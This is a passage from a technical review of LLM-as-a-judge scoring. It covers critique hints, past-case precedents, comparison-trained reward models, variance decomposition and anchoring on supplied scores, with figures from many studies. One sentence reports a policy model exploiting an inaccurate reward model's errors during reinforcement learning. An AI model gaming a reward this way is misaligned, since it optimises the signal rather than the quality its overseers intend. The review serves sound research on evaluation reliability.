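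Ye and colleagues also tested a judge without extra training, which is closer to putting a hint in a prompt. Command R+ scored single answers from 0 to 10, either directly or after writing a critique. On the reasoning pairs, the critique raised accuracy from 6.7% to 36.9%. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because ties counted as errors. The critique may therefore have helped mostly by breaking ties. The judge wrote the critique itself, so the test doesn't show how it would treat one from an earlier evaluation.

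The next study, *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), focused on the quality of the critiques. Its system, Critic-RM, writes a critique of one answer, then scores that answer with the critique as additional input. To produce training data, the researchers had a model write ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. They kept a pair of answers only if the one people preferred had the higher average score. They then had the model either merge the critiques or rank them and keep the best two.

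On RewardBench, an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences reached 86.4%, and one that used critiques in the manner of Ye and colleagues reached 87.3%. Critic-RM reached 89.6% with merged critiques and 90.5% with ranked ones. Its performance dropped without the filtering, especially on the harder chat questions. The filter compares scores with preferences, so a critique with a false claim can pass if its scores match the preferences. Critic-RM also takes longer to run because it writes a critique before scoring.

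A newer ablation in *IRPM* found a smaller benefit. Its 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 74.0% on two benchmarks when it wrote a critique before the score, and 71.6% when trained to give only a score. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet rated 95.9% of the sampled critiques as factually correct, but Wang and colleagues found that models make many mistakes when they grade critiques directly.

In all three studies, the critique came from looking at one answer on its own. Most of the models also learned during training how much weight to give the critiques, whereas an off-the-shelf judge with a hint in its prompt has had no such training. These findings support checking critiques before using them, but we can't predict from these results how much a comparison hint will help.

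### Hints from past cases

Instead of giving the judge a critique of the same output, a system can retrieve similar cases from its records and show the judge how they turned out. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with refund and claim requests. The model read a written policy, a request and three past cases, each with its facts and usually a recorded decision. The researchers could change the decisions and the facts independently.

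The main experiment used 65 requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones, such as Steam's refund rules. All were close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some of four attempts and denied in others. For each request, the researchers wrote six near-copies with a few details changed, three that deserved approval and three that deserved denial. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests when it saw no past cases. With three past cases in view, the approval rates were:

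| Recorded decision on the past cases | Their facts support approval | Their facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 41.7 points on average. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the table recorded no decisions, past cases that deserved approval led to about 26 points fewer approvals than those that deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 32.7 and 21.0 points. Even correctly labelled cases changed the approval rate, which was below 55.1% in both combinations where the label matched the facts.

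Yao and colleagues tested whether the facts simply help the model detect what a request lacks by having three people judge 40 of the requests from the policy alone. The facts lowered approval by 24.6 points where the people would approve and by 23.3 where they would deny, so they did not just correct the model toward the right answer. The cause may be a contrast effect, in which a request looks weaker next to cases that clearly qualify. The model may also detect real differences but give weight to ones that the rules don't make decisive. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

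The results differed when the past cases were near-copies of another request under the same policy. The recorded decisions then moved approval by only 9.0 points, with a margin of error wide enough to reach zero, while the facts still moved it by 22.3 points in the opposite direction. Removing old verdicts is therefore sensible but does not make past cases neutral. For the drug summaries, three excellent past summaries might make a decent one look poor, even with their scores removed.

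Quality scores may behave differently from approvals, and the requests were chosen to be borderline. On requests outside that selection, the recorded decisions from another request's cases changed approval by only 4.0 points.

Wrong records are another problem. In a test with fictional policies, the researchers flipped some of the stored decisions and had a model decide each retrieved case again before showing it. With a quarter of the decisions flipped at random, this check reduced the resulting shift by an estimated 31–50%, short of the planned 70%, partly because the checking model made errors of its own. A further analysis measured how far the flipped records moved decisions. Using the records directly produced a deviation of 18.3 points, while showing only the facts reduced it to 2.9. When the flips targeted the cases that the search ranked highest, showing only the facts left a deviation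 of 16.7 points, compared with 4.9 to 9.8 for the checking models.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that gather evidence and carry out checks before they decide. A few of these systems keep more general records, storing lessons from earlier evaluations. FACT-AUDIT, which tests fact-checking models, collects low-scoring cases and uses them to revise its list of scenarios. Another system, which critiques answers about tables, keeps a tree of error types with a critique template for each, and adds to the tree after successful refinements.

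A failure list like this could supply the general warnings described above. "Check the dose against the report" is useful for many summaries and contains neither an old score nor the facts of an old case, so there is less in it to sway the judge. However, most judges in the survey keep only notes from the current evaluation. You et al. also point to one system whose memory of case material brought limited benefit and may have spread errors. A mistaken entry in a shared list could do more damage than a mistake in a single hint because it would affect every output for which the judge retrieves it.

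### Training on comparisons instead

Training on comparisons can also improve a single-output judge, without any hint in the prompt. Two similar methods do this. *IRPM* has the judge score the better and the worse answer of a pair separately, several times each. The judge earns a reward each time it scores the better answer above the worse one's average, or the worse answer below the better one's average.

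Suppose the better answer gets scores of 8, 7, 5 and 8, and the worse one gets 6, 5, 7 and 6. The averages are 7 and 6. Training then rewards the judge for scoring the better answer 8, 7 and 8 but not 5, and for scoring the worse answer 6, 5 and 6 but not 7. The full method requires a wider gap when people's preference was stronger. Training needs only the preference, so nobody has to supply a correct score for any answer.

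*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same rule, with a slightly larger reward when the gap exceeds two points. Its judge also writes criteria for each task before scoring. The two studies' results conflict on the reward. In *PaTaRM*, a constant reward for any gap made the 8-billion-parameter judge collapse late in training. *IRPM* instead reports a collapse when the reward grew continuously with the gap, because the judge pushed its scores to the extremes. The rewards differ in other ways too, but a team that tries this will probably need some trial and error.

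Training raised the 32-billion-parameter IRPM judge's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 73.8% to 77.2%. On two of these benchmarks, IRPM reached 77.1%, compared with 77.7% for a judge trained on the same filtered data to compare answers directly. When IRPM scored each answer only once, 8.2% of pairs still tied. Averaging two scores per answer cut ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight cut them to 0.47% and raised overall accuracy to 81.4%. Averaging helped more here than Landesberg found with an untrained judge, though the tests were different.

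PaTaRM did better than a reward model that outputs only a number on some tests but not all. On RewardBench, PaTaRM's 8-billion-parameter version improved from 78.1% to 84.3%, but the number-only model reached 86.3% with the same training data. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors despite differences in style, PaTaRM reached 78.7% and the number-only model 70.3%. When each was used to pick the best of eight answers from a small model, PaTaRM's picks won 20.0% of comparisons with a stronger model's answers on AlpacaEval, and the number-only model's picks won 14.7%.

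Training the judge takes a lot of compute and data up front. The 32-billion-parameter IRPM judge took 656 GPU hours and about 21,000 preference pairs. The researchers had already removed pairs with only a slight preference, which lowered accuracy when included. Jian and colleagues likewise note that the quality of the preferences limits what their method can achieve. The extra training can save time overall when the judge is used heavily. In one reinforcement learning run, *IRPM* took 22 hours longer to train than a pairwise judge but saved 61 hours afterwards.

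A trained judge can score an output without a rival to compare it with, and without a hint that could anchor it. It also has no record of the output's known defects, so it has to find the 100 mg error on its own. Training requires access to the model's weights, which rules out many commercial judges, while a hint works with any judge that accepts a prompt. Neither study compares its trained judge with an untrained one that receives a hint, or tests whether a hint would also help a trained judge.

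## How much steadier the scores become, and when that helps

How much steadier a hint makes the scores depends on which scores someone compares, because three different quantities are involved:

- Call-to-call variance comes from asking again with the same output and the same hint.
- Hint-to-hint variance is how much the output's average score changes when the judge gets a different hint about it, for example because the comparison used another rival.
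- The spread between outputs is how far apart the judge's average scores for good and bad outputs are.

Call-to-call and hint-to-hint variance are noise, since the output itself hasn't changed. The spread between outputs is what allows the judge to rank them.

A hint can reduce both the noise in the scores and the gap between good and bad summaries. Suppose that without hints, a good and a bad summary average two points apart, and the scores of each have a standard deviation of 1.2. If the noise follows a normal curve, scoring each summary once puts them in the wrong order about 12% of the time. Now suppose hints cut the standard deviation to 0.5, but list faults in both summaries and narrow the gap between their averages to half a point. The wrong order then comes up about 24% of the time, twice as often as before, even though the scores are more than twice as steady.

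Steadier scores don't always make AI systems easier to tell apart. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, questions chosen because systems answer them differently gave noisier scores than questions from the benchmark MT-Bench, but separated the systems better. With 30 questions scored from 0 to 5, the smallest difference between two systems that one judge could reliably detect was 0.63 points on MT-Bench and 1.24 on the chosen questions. However, the systems' average scores covered only 1.09 points on MT-Bench, against 2.63 on the chosen questions. The smallest detectable difference was therefore larger relative to the standard deviation between systems on MT-Bench, at 2.67 times that deviation, against 1.77 times on the chosen questions.

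### What repeated calls with one hint leave out

Let S be the score of one fixed output and h the hint in the prompt. Write E for an average, so that E[S] is the average over all hints and calls, and E[S|h] the average over calls with one particular hint. The distance between a single score and the overall average then has two parts:

S − E[S] = (S − E[S|h]) + (E[S|h] − E[S])

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the average square of each bracket, plus a cross term that contains their product. The cross term is zero, because for any given hint the second bracket is a fixed number and the first averages out to nothing. What remains is the law of total variance:

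Var(S) = E[Var(S|h)] + Var(E[S|h])

On the right, E[Var(S|h)] is the call-to-call variance and Var(E[S|h]) is the hint-to-hint variance. Repeating the call ten times with one hint measures only the call-to-call variance for that hint.

Repeated calls with the same hint can miss most of the variance in scores, as the drug-trial summary shows. Suppose half of all comparisons use a rival with the correct dose. These produce a hint about the dose, and the summary averages 3 with that hint. The other half use a rival that mentions the side effect but repeats the wrong dose. These produce a hint about the omission, and the summary averages 5 with that hint. With either hint, the standard deviation between calls is 0.5, so the call-to-call variance is 0.25. The hint-to-hint variance is 1, because 3 and 5 are each one point from the overall average of 4. The total variance is therefore 1.25, but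 repeated calls with the dose hint would show only 0.25.

Averaging more calls barely helps when they all use the same hint. The average of eight such calls has a variance of 1 + 0.25/8, or 1.03. Using a separately produced hint for each call would reduce the variance to 1.25/8, or 0.16, but that requires eight comparisons. Merging the checked claims from several comparisons into one hint is probably better, because the score then depends less on any single rival.

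The same pair of answers can produce different hints, because the judge's verdict can change between calls. For Yagubyan's closely matched answers, a majority vote needed 11 comparisons on average to match the verdict of 50 comparisons with 95% probability, though pairs with a clearer winner should need fewer.

### Measurements of the hidden part

No study appears to have split the variance this way for comparison hints, but Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, did so for scoring criteria. Their generative reward model reads the user's request and writes criteria for a good response. It then scores each response against those criteria, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. The researchers sampled four scores with a single set of criteria, and four more with a new set each time. The table gives the variance of the scores and the model's accuracy, averaged over three benchmarks:

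| Model | Variance, same criteria | Variance, new criteria each time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 0.621 | 1.423 | 72.8% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 0.482 | 0.893 | 76.5% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.181 | 0.441 | 81.1% |

The variance with new criteria corresponds to the total, Var(S). Subtracting the variance with fixed criteria leaves the part due to the criteria, which was 0.802 (56% of the total) before training and 0.260 (59%) after. Training made the scores much steadier, but repeating the call with fixed criteria would have missed more than half of the variance in both cases.

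A false hint could move the score further than an odd criterion would, because it gives the judge someone's finding rather than something to look for. But a checked hint that points to a passage might move the score less, because the judge can look the passage up.

Hu and colleagues' method for picking training examples is worth copying. For each request, they sampled three sets of criteria and kept the one with the steadiest scores, but only if all three sets had put the better response ahead in every combination of scores. Without that condition, they could have favoured a set that gives every response the same mark, which is also a risk when selecting hints for steadiness.

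Using the same judge throughout similarly hides variance, because repeat tests with one judge can't show how much judges differ. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested stability with ten runs per judge. The standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 between runs, depending on the measure, and 0.100 to 0.221 between three different judges. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in how generously judges score made up more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark's results at the default setting.

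In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors in two applications were 53–70% smaller than ones that accounted for variation from the choice of judge and prompt. More data makes the problem worse, because the reported margin of error narrows while the variance from those choices stays the same.

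Repeated calls were also poor value for money in Messing's safety test of 141 answers. Using three judges and three prompt wordings, without repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single judge and prompt. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats per combination would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, but the wordings were all versions of the same request. Hints about different defects differ in content, so this result doesn't show that the variance between hints is small.

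Repeated calls with the same hint can still be worthwhile when most of the noise comes from variation between those calls. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) applied the law of total variance to benchmark questions, with the question in place of the hint. When two models answered the same questions, sampling their answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions did, so averaging several answers helped considerably. A small pilot with several hints per output and a few calls per hint would show whether the choice of hint or the repeated calls add more noise for a given judge.

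### When averaging beats a hint

Noise is only one source of error. Let d be the score the output deserves, and suppose someone averages k independent calls. The error of that average is its distance from the judge's long-run average, plus the distance from the long-run average to d, which is the bias. Squaring and averaging removes the cross term as before. The variance of an average of k independent calls is the variance of one call divided by k, so:

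mean squared error = bias² + variance/k

Averaging reduces the variance but leaves the bias untouched. Suppose an invented judge without a hint has a standard deviation of 1.2 and no bias. With a hint, its standard deviation drops to 0.5, but its scores average 0.6 points too low. The errors are then as follows:

| Calls averaged | Error without the hint (1.44/k) | Error with the hint (0.36 + 0.25/k) |
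|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The hint reduces the error when averaging up to three calls and increases it from four onwards. Averaging more calls never brings the error with the hint below 0.36, the square of its bias. The bias in this example is made up, but experiments confirm that seeing earlier scores biases judges.

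The table also overstates the hint's benefit, because it leaves out the calls needed to make one. Comparing in both orders, checking the claims and rewriting them takes at least four calls before the judge gives its first score. Using all five calls for unhinted scores would reduce the error to 1.44/5, or 0.29, which is less than half the hinted judge's 0.61. Steadiness alone is therefore a weak reason to produce a new hint, but a better reason to use an existing critique, such as one from a comparison run to choose between two models.

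In the drug example, however, the judge without a hint is biased too, and the hint helps at any number of calls. The unhinted scores averaged four points too high, which contributes 16 to the squared error no matter how many calls there are. The hinted scores averaged 3.6 against a deserved 3. Their bias of 0.6 and standard deviation of about 0.5 are the same as those of the invented judge in the table. The hint reduced the bias by pointing out a mistake that the judge kept overlooking.

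Averaging the scores from repeated calls can replace a hint that only steadies them, but it can't supply information the judge is missing. To find out whether a hint adds such information, a team needs some outputs with trustworthy scores, such as scores from an expert, because repeated calls alone won't show it.

The shift a hint causes in an output's score is part of that score's bias, so averaging more calls with the same hint won't remove it. Across many outputs with one hint each, the expected squared error is the square of the average bias, plus the hint-to-hint variance, plus the call-to-call variance divided by k, the number of calls per output. Hints that cause no bias on average can therefore still make individual scores inaccurate.

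### Averaging, scored examples and criteria in practice

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* compared averaging with two kinds of added context. It used 1,753 examples from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, each with a request and four responses, one of them correct. The judge scored each response separately from 1 to 10. A result counted as right only if the correct response scored higher than the other three, so any tie for first place was an error.

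One kind of added context was a scored example, taken from another request. The other was a criterion of one sentence, which depended on the type of task. For factual questions, it told the judge to concentrate on whether the response was correct and free of unsupported statements. These are the accuracies with GPT-5.4 as the judge:

| Added to the prompt | One call | Eight calls averaged |
|---|---|---|
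| Nothing | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A good response with its score | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| A bad response with its score | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| A scored response from another type of task | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| A one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |

The scored examples added about one to two points with one call but almost nothing with eight, because averaging had already removed most of the noise they could reduce. With eight calls, the good response came out half a point below the plain prompt. An example from another type of task worked about as well as one from the same type, which suggests that the judge only learned how to use the scale.

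The criterion still added 2.1 points with eight calls, but it worked differently, by helping the judge separate the responses better. Ties fell from 4.5% to 3.2%, while the standard deviation between calls was almost unchanged, at 0.31 compared with 0.32.

But the benefit depended heavily on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and eight calls, the criterion raised overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, from 82.7% to 83.4%. On mathematics, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 75.3%, while GPT-5.4's rose from 74.9% to 79.2%. The mathematics set has only 183 examples, but a drop of almost 14 points is hard to attribute to chance. The criterion asked for valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate answer. If a sensible one-sentence criterion can make a good judge less accurate, a longer and more specific hint needs testing with the judge that will use it.

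Averaging had the largest effect in the study. Averaging two calls gave 77.3% and three gave 78.4%, while going from three to eight added only 3.1 points. Weaker judges gained more, with GPT-5.4 nano rising from 52.3% to 71.4%. Eight scores cost only about five times as much as one, because the provider charged for the prompt once. Scores still varied at temperature zero, so averaging eight calls raised GPT-5.4 from 72.5% to 77.1% even there.

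These gains are much larger than the three points Landesberg got from averaging five scores. One likely reason is that the study counts ties as errors. With one call, 20.4% of the examples ended in a tie, and averaging cut that to 4.5%. Breaking those ties at random would also have produced some correct answers, so part of the improvement is weak evidence of better judgment.

Combining the criterion with a scored example didn't help. With eight calls, a judge given both reached 82.6%, slightly below a judge given only the criterion, though the difference is within the margin of error.

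These results apply only partly to hints, because the study's prompt included a scored example rather than a critique. The example showed a number without reasons and had no information about the response the judge was scoring. An example like that can make a judge stricter but can't identify a wrong dose in a summary. A hint that identifies such an error may remain useful after eight calls, much as the criterion did.

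The study could also have missed a harmful shift in scores, because the judge saw the same example with all four responses to a request. If the example lowered all four scores by a point, the winner and the accuracy would stay the same. That is fine for picking the best response, but it matters to a team that releases only summaries scoring 7 or more. When each output gets its own hint, an unfair hint can also change the ranking.

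Hu and colleagues compared two ways of having Qwen3-Max write its criteria. In one, it wrote them after reading each response. In the other, it wrote them from the request alone, so all responses shared the same criteria. Shared criteria raised accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two responses per request, 1.0 with four and 1.5 with six. This is some evidence for ranking several summaries with one general list of common defects rather than a separate hint for each summary.

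### Narrower scores after written reasoning

Giving a judge a finished critique as a hint is similar to having it write an explanation before its score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the effect of such explanations by directly reading the probabilities the judge gave each score from 1 to 9, with and without a written explanation.

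For GPT-4o on the RewardBench benchmark, the explanation cut the standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3. It didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.4% when the score was the average weighted by the probabilities, and rose from 84.0% to 85.1% when it was the judge's most probable score. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate with an explanation under both methods, and its accuracy with the weighted average fell from 79.3% to 72.7%.

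One way to read this is with the law of total variance. The judge wrote a single explanation, always taking the most probable next word, and the researchers then measured the spread of the scores that could follow it. This spread is Var(S|h), with the explanation in place of the hint. A different explanation might have led to a different score, and the figure of 0.039 doesn't include that variation. Once the judge has written one line of argument, the score probabilities no longer show how uncertain it was beforehand. A critique supplied as a hint would probably narrow the spread of scores too, whether or not the critique was right.

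The researchers in this study used judges from 2024 or earlier and tried only one prompt for each setting. They also didn't average over several explanations, which would have restored some of the lost variation. Even so, the results are a good reason not to take a narrow score distribution as a sign of a good hint.

The weighted average is also a cheap alternative to repeated calls, if the provider reveals the probabilities. It beat the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons, mainly because it breaks ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs when it wrote no explanation, and on those pairs the weighted average was higher for the right response 72% of the time. When nearly all the probability falls on one score, the weighted average is close to that score and adds little. A hint that narrows the distribution would therefore make this method less useful.

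### How little of a score may reflect quality

*Ask Which, Not How Good* also measured how much of the variation in single scores comes from differences between systems. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) and repeated every score three times. On MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, differences between systems accounted for only 4.1–4.5% of the variance. The rest came from the questions, the judges, combinations of these factors, and noise between repeats.

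Much of that remainder does no harm in a comparison. A hard question lowers every system's score, and so does a strict judge, which leaves the differences between systems intact. The error that does affect a comparison is:

error variance = SQ/q + SJ/j + SQJ/(qj) + R/(qjr)

Here q is the number of questions, j the number of judges and r the number of repeats. SQ is the variance from some systems doing unusually well on some questions. SJ is the variance from some judges favouring some systems, and SQJ is the variance from a judge favouring a system on particular questions. R is the noise between repeats. Repeating calls reduces only R's contribution, and adding questions does not reduce SJ's.

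With a single judge, adding questions can therefore raise reliability only up to a ceiling. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ceiling for MT-Bench was 0.600 across all nine judges and 0.798 across the six current ones. For every budget the study examined, the best plan was to run each judge once per question and use the remaining calls for more questions and more judges. A team that scores one output has no further questions to average over, so repeats are more useful to it than to a benchmark. But repeats wouldn't reduce a judge's lasting reaction to a hint, just as they don't reduce SJ.

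Changing the prompt improved reliability more than adding judges did. The study replaced its general instructions with MT-Bench's original ones, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On matched material, this raised the systems' share of the variance from 4.8% to 8.4% and cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. The result is encouraging for hints, because they also give the judge information it can use to find errors. But the wording and scale changed at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much the reference answers contributed.

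Higher reliability brought only a modest gain in accuracy. On SummEval, a set of expert-rated summaries, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with the experts' ranking of the systems (rank correlation) rose from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving well before the largest setup.

The service the study used to call the judges stored earlier responses, and at first it returned an identical stored copy for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges appear perfectly consistent. A team that tests a hint through such a service would measure no variance between calls and might credit the hint for that consistency.

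### The spread as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a loss of spread is a problem in itself, because a model learns little from outputs with nearly equal rewards.

Razin, Wang and colleagues proved a version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They call the spread of rewards across a model's likely outputs the reward variance, which is desirable here. The time training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time, even if the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly.

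The researchers also tested this by training Pythia 2.8B, a small language model. They treated one strong reward model's scores as the truth, then made a second version by squeezing those scores together without changing their order. The squeezed version ranked 100% of pairs correctly, but its reward variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary reward model that ranked 66% of Pythia's own outputs correctly. Pythia's true reward rose significantly more slowly with the squeezed version than with less accurate reward models. The researchers had already put all the rewards on a common scale, so just multiplying the scores can't solve the problem.

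Accuracy still matters, because with an inaccurate reward model the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall during long training, as Pythia learned to exploit the errors. When the task is only to pick the best of several finished outputs, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close together its scores are. A hint that pushes nearly every output down to a 2 or 3 could therefore slow down training without harming selection.

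To check for this, a team should score each output several times and compare the averages. Single scores differ partly because of noise between calls, and a model can't learn anything useful from that noise.

Reducing the noise can help training if the scores keep their spread. Training Qwen3 8B with Hu and colleagues' reward model raised its Arena-Hard score from 66.5 to 75.7 when each reward came from one evaluation, and to 78.3 when each was the average of four. On a separate set of creative-writing prompts, the score rose from 14.4 to 42.9 with one evaluation and to 48.0 with four. The margins of error are about two points, so the benefit of averaging is clearer for creative writing than for Arena-Hard.

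## How far supplied scores and verdicts pull a judge

A hint anchors a judge when it moves the score further than the evidence in the hint justifies. Detecting anchoring therefore requires an estimate of how far the score should have moved.

### How much weight a hint deserves

Suppose the judge would score an output x without a hint, and the hint implies a score of y. A hint without any number still implies a score, because some scores fit the defects it lists better than others. If the judge puts a weight of w on the hint, its new score is:

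(1 − w)x + wy

Assume that x and y are both right on average and that their errors are independent. Write V for the variance of the judge's own score and H for the variance of the score the hint implies. The new score then has a mean squared error of:

(1 − w)²V + w²H

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives −2(1 − w)V + 2wH = 0, so the best weight is:

w* = V / (V + H)

A noisy judge should lean heavily on an accurate hint, and a steady judge should lean less on a noisy one. If the judge's own scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the hint's implied scores one of 0.9, the variances are 1.44 and 0.81, and the best weight is 1.44/2.25, or 0.64. Other weights cost accuracy on both sides:

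| Weight on the hint | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.81 |

If this judge would have given 7 and the hint implies 3, the best score is 7 − 0.64 × 4, or about 4.4, so a drop of more than two and a half points is a correct use of the evidence. A drop to 3.4 would mean the judge gave the hint a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.64. That counts as anchoring by this standard, though the score would still be more accurate than if the judge had ignored the hint.

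With a worse hint, whose implied scores have a standard deviation of 2, the best weight falls to 0.26. A weight of 0.9 then gives an error of 3.25, more than twice the error without a hint. In general, a hint increases the error once its weight is more than double the best weight.

Both assumptions are optimistic. A model that writes the critique and also gives the score will probably make some of the same mistakes in both. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine different judges, which made them worth only 2.18 independent votes. With that correlation, the lowest possible error in the example above would be 0.70 instead of 0.52. A hint that lists only faults may also imply scores that are too low on average, a bias the formula leaves out.

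For verdicts, the equivalent standard is Bayes' rule. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that an output passes, and a reviewer who is right 70% of the time reports that it fails. The judge's confidence in a pass should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so it should keep its verdict.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked language models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then showed them the answer of an invented second model with a stated accuracy. The models gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that supported it, which doesn't fit Bayes' rule. They were answering questions, not judging, but a list of defects likewise contradicts a judge that was about to give a high score.

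### Earlier scores that carry no information

A random score is worth nothing as evidence, so any pull toward it is too much. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* uses this to measure anchoring in eight judges. They scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, five each from summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. A score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. The prompt had three versions:

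- The plain version contained the task, the answer and the criteria.
- The revision version also described the answer as a revision.
- The anchored version added an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers picked at random between 0 and 3.99.

Nothing in the prompt revealed that the earlier score was random. With 100 calls for each combination of judge, answer, version and temperature, the experiment produced 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the anchored version with the plain one:

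| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically clear for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, though for Llama 3.3 70B it was tiny. Model size doesn't predict the effect, and neither does general ability, since the scores from two of the strongest models moved the most. A small shift can also matter a lot near a cutoff. Gemma's scores fell by only 0.07 points on average, but the share of answers it accepted fell by almost 6 percentage points.

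The effect also depended on the task. Scores fell by about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but by only 0.05 for code reviews.

The researchers tested whether a lower earlier score pulls harder, using a creative-writing answer that GPT-4.1 scored 5.00 without any additions. The revision note alone lowered the average to 4.80, and an earlier score lowered it to 4.36. Whether that earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. In all four cases, the probability that the new score began with a 4 rose from 7% to nearly 100%. The paper calls this a threshold-like response. A weighted average can't describe it, because the judge reacted to the presence of a low score and not to its value.

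This pattern isn't general, however. Llama 3.2 3B showed it only in part, and the two larger Llama models hardly reacted. GPT-4.1 also behaved differently on a summary about relativity. Its average fell from 4.25 to 3.82 when it saw earlier scores that averaged 2.48, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24 on the earlier scores. Each additional point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.27, which is close to the same weight. GPT-4.1 scored this summary much as if it were taking a weighted average, with a quarter of the weight on a worthless earlier score.

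The experiment tests only a downward pull, because every earlier score was below 4 and the answers deserved 3 to 5. It also can't isolate the effect of the score, because the anchored prompt also added an attempt number. A judge that believes the earlier score is real has some reason to be strict, since a revision of a failed answer may still have faults. In that case, the responsibility lies with whoever left a meaningless score in the prompt.

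### Wrong labels, warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The same paper tested supplied verdicts on 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. Humans had sorted the items into three categories, and an older classifier had classified about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 then judged the items again.

The classifier had got 222 items wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them (21.62%) without the old label in view and 25 (11.26%) with it. The note about a revision, shown without a label, made no real difference. For the 219 items that the classifier had got right, the researchers supplied a wrong label instead. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly on its own, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%).

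The researchers then tried two additions to the prompt. One told the judge to analyse each criterion separately before deciding, and the other warned it to disregard earlier scores and other metadata. The table shows the results on the relativity summary and on the two groups of items:

| Added instruction | Change in the summary's score | Errors corrected, without and with the old label | Correct judgments switched to the wrong label |
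|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 21.6%, 11.3% | 10.2% |
| Reason step by step | −0.63 | 36.9%, 22.5% | 13.4% |
| Disregard earlier scores | −0.46 | 29.7%, 22.5% | 4.3% |

The warning worked fairly well for labels. With it, accuracy on the second group was 74.4% whether or not the judge saw the wrong label, whereas without it the wrong label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. But the warning didn't reduce the drop in the summary's score. It only stopped that score from varying with the size of the earlier score, so a team that checked only for that variation would wrongly conclude that the warning had solved the problem.

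Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4.1 correct old errors, even when it could see the old label, but it increased the shift in the summary's score by about half. The numerical test used only one summary and one judge, so it's weak evidence about warnings in general. A blanket warning would also defeat the purpose of a comparison hint, which the judge is meant to use. Leaving old scores and verdicts out of the prompt is more reliable than asking the judge to ignore them.

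### Reference answers and neighbouring scores

A prompt can also include an example answer with a score attached. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave five judges an example answer labelled with a score from 1 to 5 and asked them to score a second answer to the same task. When the label was between 1 and 4, the judges tended to give the second answer a similar score. The effect was especially strong for DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models.

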